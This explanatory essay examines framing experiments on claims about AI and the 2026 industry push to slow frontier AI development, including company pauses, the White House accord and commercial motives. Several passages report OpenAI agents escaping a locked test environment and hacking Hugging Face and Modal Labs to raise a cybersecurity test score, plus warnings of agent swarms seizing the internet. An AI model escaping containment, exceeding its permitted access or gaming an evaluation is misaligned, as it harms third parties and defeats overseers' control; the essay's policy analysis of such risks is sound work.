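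A false message can have a large effect in an experiment. The optimistic and pessimistic politicians could not both be right about jobs, yet the optimistic one increased the use of pro-market arguments by 8.3 points, and the pessimistic one increased mentions of job losses by even more. Opponents of SB 1047 could have run the same kind of experiment on the claim that the bill would send developers to jail, and a large effect would not have made the claim true.

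The FrameWorks guide recommends calming people by saying that AI finds patterns in large amounts of data but isn't aware or conscious as humans are. In focus groups and interviews, people who had argued that AI might one day take over seemed reassured and began to describe AI as a technology humans can control. FrameWorks counts this as a success because it frees them to think about bias and discrimination.

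The reassurance doesn't follow from the definition, because whether a system is conscious and whether people can control it are separate questions. A chess program has no awareness, yet it beats the person who wrote it. Researchers who fear a loss of control worry about very capable systems that pursue the wrong goals, which a system could do without feeling anything. Some of them may be wrong about how likely this is, but telling people that AI isn't conscious doesn't address their concern.

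Kendall-Taylor mentions the OpenAI agents that breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. He criticises policymakers for talking about the agents as if they were film characters with emotions, and wants them to examine the companies that build such systems. That is reasonable advice, but a policymaker could follow it and still conclude that OpenAI had lost control of its agents for a time. If so, "humans control AI" is a goal for regulation, and people who take it as a fact may see less need for the rules that would achieve it.

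FrameWorks notices a similar problem with the same definition. People who hear that AI relies on data and lacks human fallibility may conclude that it is objective, so FrameWorks recommends explaining how data can be biased. Its guide offers no equivalent correction for people who conclude that AI is safely under control, because FrameWorks treats the fear that AI is not under control as the misconception.

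### How long effects last and what opponents do to them

Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of their participants again about two months later. They found no difference between the four groups in demand for intervention or in support for any particular policy. By then Donald Trump had won the American election and the German government had fallen, so there had been plenty of other political news to occupy participants.

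The second survey was too small to rule out a modest lasting effect. If the groups were about equal in size, the standard error of the difference between any two was about 2.5 points. The survey would probably have detected an effect as large as the original 6.7 points, but it could easily have missed a remaining effect of 2 or 3 points. Still, the experiment gives no reason to think that reading one statement changed anyone's views for long.

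Outside experiments, people hear claims about AI repeatedly, over years and from many speakers, so these claims could have a larger effect than any message in an experiment. They could also have a smaller effect, because people can ignore them, while participants in these experiments had to read their message and pass a test on it. If most people have already heard many times that AI is unstoppable, hearing it again in an experiment may have no effect, even if the earlier repetitions had a large one.

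Opponents also reply to each other, and the balanced statement gives a rough idea of what happens when people hear both sides. It raised demand for intervention by 4 points, while the midpoint between the effects of the pessimistic and optimistic statements was an increase of about 2. Warnings may outweigh promises when people hear both, but the gap is small enough to be due to chance. One politician who sees two sides is also easier to listen to than two who accuse each other of lying. To test a real dispute, researchers would have to give people a claim and a rebuttal, and vary the order and the delay between them.

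### The distance from a survey answer to a law

A message that raises support for intervention from 64 to 71 percent may have no political effect, because a majority already supported it. The number of people who care enough to act or change their vote matters more. The petition results are discouraging here, since fewer than one in ten of those who said they would sign did so. Even when signatures arrive, legislators have other business to deal with and may doubt that anyone will remember the issue at the next election.

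These experiments also did not test the people who made the decisions in the earlier cases. Governor Newsom heard from members of Congress, lobbyists, scientists and the bill's sponsor before he vetoed SB 1047. He had weeks to consider it and a political career to protect. A sentence that shifts an ordinary survey participant's answer by a few points might not influence him, or might influence him only because he thinks it has influenced voters.

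Researchers could experiment on legislators by sending different letters to randomly chosen offices and comparing the votes. But California's legislature has only 120 members. With 60 in each group and opinion evenly divided, researchers could reliably detect an effect only if one letter changed the votes of about a quarter of the members who received it. Members also talk to one another, so a letter to one office would soon reach others. A single governor or president can't be compared with a control group, so researchers would have to rely on process tracing.

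## Calls from AI companies for slower development in 2026

Leaders of AI companies had long justified building a dangerous technology by saying that someone else would build it if they didn't. In 2026 several of them said the industry should slow down. In January Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said humanity was entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). By September he was writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models."

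His two statements are consistent because he rejected the claim that AI's pace is fixed but largely accepted the claim that AI will arrive. In November he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

### From a conditional offer to the July letter

Some of the people who called for slower AI development in 2026 wanted governments to create ways to slow it down. Others offered to slow down if their rivals did, and a few companies slowed part of their own work without waiting for anyone else.

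In June, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, said they wanted leading developers and governments to be able to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development together, Quartz reported. They were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the company as saying that this "is not inevitable". But Anthropic supported a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped under the same conditions, according to Fortune (2026). A company that expects a rival to refuse can make such an offer without expecting to have to pause.

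On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a locked testing environment and reached the internet. The agents hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. He later said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare.

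A week after the disclosure, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list made by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. The software developer Simon Willison later gave a total of 1,324. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

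The blogger thezvi reproduced the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that society "may need the option to buy time". They also wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier". The Decoder correctly noted that they did not call for a stop or a pause. CNN's Gold, however, began her report by saying that staff had urged the government to slow AI development, and quoted the actual request only further down.

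The signatories agreed with the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic that competition makes it hard for any company to hold back alone. But the founders assumed that no agreement could bind everyone, while the signatories treated this as a problem that engineers and diplomats might solve. Some of the signatories' employers had just made that problem harder. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* points out that the companies had championed openness only days before, and a model can't be withdrawn once it is published. Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign the letter supporting open models.

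### Amodei's essay and the replies

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development. First, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next generation. The second reason was the Hugging Face breach. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He said that similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

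Some journalists made the breach sound milder than it was by presenting it as part of a collaboration, which Hugging Face had not agreed to. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* described an agent in "a joint project between OpenAI and Hugging Face", and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* called the episode an experiment by the two companies.

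Amodei thought that the six-month pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He argued that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the danger. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he wanted companies to use the time to run their operations more carefully, align models better, study what happens inside them, and improve testing.

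He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Amodei opened with a call to slow down, but Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Evaluators can check whether a company has slowed down, but their presence doesn't slow it. The second step would directly limit the pace, but it requires other companies to agree and the government to be involved, because competitors that agree to hold back may break antitrust law. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

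*Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes Altman's reply that he agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would also let in evaluators. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Outlook India notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Mark Zuckerberg was more enthusiastic about audits. Later that month, he welcomed a White House agreement on internal controls as "a significant positive step" in a post that did not mention the speed of development.

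In November Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a more specific proposal. He wanted developers to agree on limits they would not cross until researchers could understand and monitor AI better (The Straits Times, *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*). He suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and a model that gives each correct next piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. But a developer can also make a model more capable by training it on tasks after it has learned to predict text, so a limit based on perplexity alone would be easy to get around. Pachocki mentioned other measurements, but he did not say what the first limit should be or when it should apply.

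On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that included a waiting period during which a company could not use a new model to improve future ones.

| Date | Who | What they asked for or promised | Does it depend on others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic | A way for companies and governments to slow or pause AI together | Yes, on leading companies in several countries |
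| 28 July | More than 1,100 employees | Tools for slowing AI development | Yes, on the US government and others |
| 12 September | Amodei | Evaluators inside companies | No |
| 12 September | Amodei | Limits on the pace of progress | Yes, on rivals and governments |
| 22 November | Pachocki | Common limits on how capable models become | Yes, on rivals |
| 30 November | Amodei | A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Yes, on Congress |
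| 30 November | Anthropic | A waiting period of 14 days | No |

### What a pause at one company can show

OpenAI paused training after the July breach. In September it again paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and later acknowledged that this had hurt it competitively, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage of building a new model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic said no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that staff used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues.

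These pauses are good evidence against the idea that competition leaves a company no choice. Both companies stopped work they could have continued, and both remained among the leading developers. If the number of security fixes is roughly right, Anthropic's pause was useful even though no rival joined it.

They are much weaker evidence that anyone can slow the industry. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Suppose Anthropic would have built a model with some dangerous ability on 1 June and Google on 20 June. If Anthropic delays by six weeks, to 13 July, Google still builds its model on 20 June, so the ability arrives only 19 days later. If Google was going to be first anyway, Anthropic's delay doesn't change the date. A company with enough chips might also make up some of the lost time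 by training faster.

The pauses were also short enough to be relatively safe for the companies. Amodei considered six weeks "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He also estimated that American models rarely lead Chinese ones by more than 6 to 12 months. A company that leads by three months can wait six weeks and still be ahead. The evidence against the inevitability claim would be much stronger if a company kept waiting after a rival had overtaken it, or if all the leading companies stopped together.

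Under Anthropic's 14-day rule, the company will wait two weeks after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer hopelessly inadequate and assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models separate today's AI from dangerous AI. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days. Six of the 60- to 90-day waits that Amodei wants Congress to require would add 360 to 540 days, which is close to the low end of the extra year or two he hoped for in September. These figures are upper limits on the delay, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

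### The US government's answer

President Trump rejected a slowdown soon after Amodei's September essay. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, as Alberto quotes him. Altman answered, "But you could win the Nobel Peace Prize, tho." The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The newspaper had grounds for this reading, because Amodei wanted to cooperate with China on safety while continuing to deny it advanced chips.

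Trump's refusal also made it harder for AI companies to coordinate a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government to help companies discuss limits and to provide narrow exemptions from antitrust law. At a staff meeting in September, Altman had raised the idea of slowing down together with other companies, and Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* also noted the antitrust obstacle. Without the government's help, companies that coordinate risk a lawsuit, and companies that don't want to coordinate can use that risk as a respectable excuse.

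On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of its text. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee these measures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it is not a law, does not appoint a common auditor and does not specify how to test.

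The accord resembles the first of Amodei's steps but leaves out his limits on speed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". At the end of November the accord was still voluntary, and Amodei was asking Congress for legislation.

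On the same day, Trump ordered the government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allowed. Two months later, the government-funded broadcaster VOA was writing "SI" in its news reports. Researchers had used "superintelligence" for a kind of AI that does not exist yet, and many of them want to prevent or delay it. When officials use almost the same word for existing products, a proposal to ban superintelligence sounds like a proposal to ban chatbots. Nobody appears to have tested whether the new name has changed anyone's opinion.

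Trump was more willing to talk to China than his remark about winning suggests. After he met Xi Jinping in September, the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before the next Trump–Xi meeting, in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good ways of testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control, and setting up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

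After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, neither government included this in a written statement. Even if both governments keep to it, the agreement limits only how armed forces use AI, not how fast companies develop it. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent as saying it had "nothing to do with competition". Days earlier, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to chips.

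At a summit in Shenzhen the same month, Trump opposed any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle AI, though he added, "We have to be careful." His opposition may matter less after the Democrats' large gains in the midterm elections. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, which goes well beyond what the companies have proposed.

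### Why the companies changed their language

New evidence of danger best explains the timing of Altman's change. In 2023 he had told senators that he preferred safety tests to a fixed-length pause. In July 2026 he began to talk about pacing AI within days of disclosing that his company's agents had broken into other companies. The breach cannot explain Anthropic's conditional offer, which came a month earlier. Clark and Favaro's stated reason was that AI was doing more and more of the work of building AI. METR, a nonprofit outside evaluator, later found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, which supported part of their concern.

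Staff may have pushed their employers in the same direction. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) links Altman's September meeting to resignations and to public warnings from former researchers. Altman said that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI for weeks. Companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. Amodei tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. But senior executives also signed the July letter, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, so it was not simply a revolt by staff.

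Public opinion is a weaker explanation for the timing, because polls had found majorities in favour of slower AI since 2023. It may have mattered more once AI became an election issue. Altman said putting safety first would have a downside but was worth it to maintain confidence in American companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). He could have meant the confidence of voters, customers or Congress.

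There are several commercial explanations, and they don't all fit the same company:

- **Protecting a lead.** Alberto considers Anthropic and OpenAI well ahead of everyone else. Common limits could preserve their positions and burden smaller competitors. The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam objects that rules written with the largest companies would "close the club behind them". But Musk, whose company is behind, also supported Amodei.
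- **Selling shares.** Anthropic was preparing to list its shares when Amodei wrote his first essay. Its shares rose by about 8 percent on the morning of the second. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* cautions that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise says little about the essay.
- **A shortage of chips.** In the week that Altman discussed slowing down, OpenAI stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription because it was short of computing power. A company in that position loses less by pausing training, since it can use the chips to serve paying customers.

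Anthropic described the same delay differently to investors. In its October filing, it said it had postponed pretraining "for more than a month", according to Tech Trenches, and listed this among the risks to the business because safety measures could slow the company relative to competitors. A company would be unlikely to invent a delay for publicity and then report it in a document where false statements carry legal penalties. The filing makes it more likely that the delay was real and set the company back, but it doesn't show why Anthropic delayed.

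Internal records and lobbying could help distinguish between these explanations. If danger was the main reason, memos from before the announcements should describe particular failures and what staff had to fix before training resumed. Records of how OpenAI used its chips during a pause would show whether it was mainly relieving a shortage. If staff pressure was decisive, records should show that executives discussed resignations and recruitment when they chose the terms. A company that wants to protect its lead should support limits that bind its rivals and oppose those that burden it more than them. Researchers could check this against its lobbying on particular clauses.

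On the public evidence, growing danger seems to be the best explanation for why these companies raised the subject in the summer of 2026. Commercial interest explains more about the terms they offered. The most burdensome measures mostly apply only if rivals accept them too, though this condition would also be sensible for a company that sincerely feared being the only one to stop.

### Whether conduct has followed the words

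Anthropic has kept part of its promise about evaluators. It agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and METR published findings the next month. However, thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given evaluators the full access an employee has, partly to protect their intellectual property.

Anthropic also kept releasing products, launching Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and two more models on 9 November. This was consistent with his promise, since he had said that pacing would not halt progress, but customers would have noticed little difference. Later in November the company paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. It had also held back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June, and Amodei thought this had probably lost it much of a lead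 of several months. That was a larger sacrifice than the six-week delay, and Anthropic made it before the public calls for pacing began.

Companies have made the least progress on slowing down together. In October Altman presented three proposals for pacing development to his staff, and The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that developers would find it very hard to agree on one. At the end of November OpenAI was still proposing common limits. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, but they have not said what evidence would make them stop.

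Outsiders will also have trouble checking whether Anthropic's training delay is as long as it claims, because only the company knew the original date. Amodei has said Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January. An extension while Google kept releasing models would be better evidence of restraint than the first six weeks of delay, particularly if METR could confirm what remained to be fixed.
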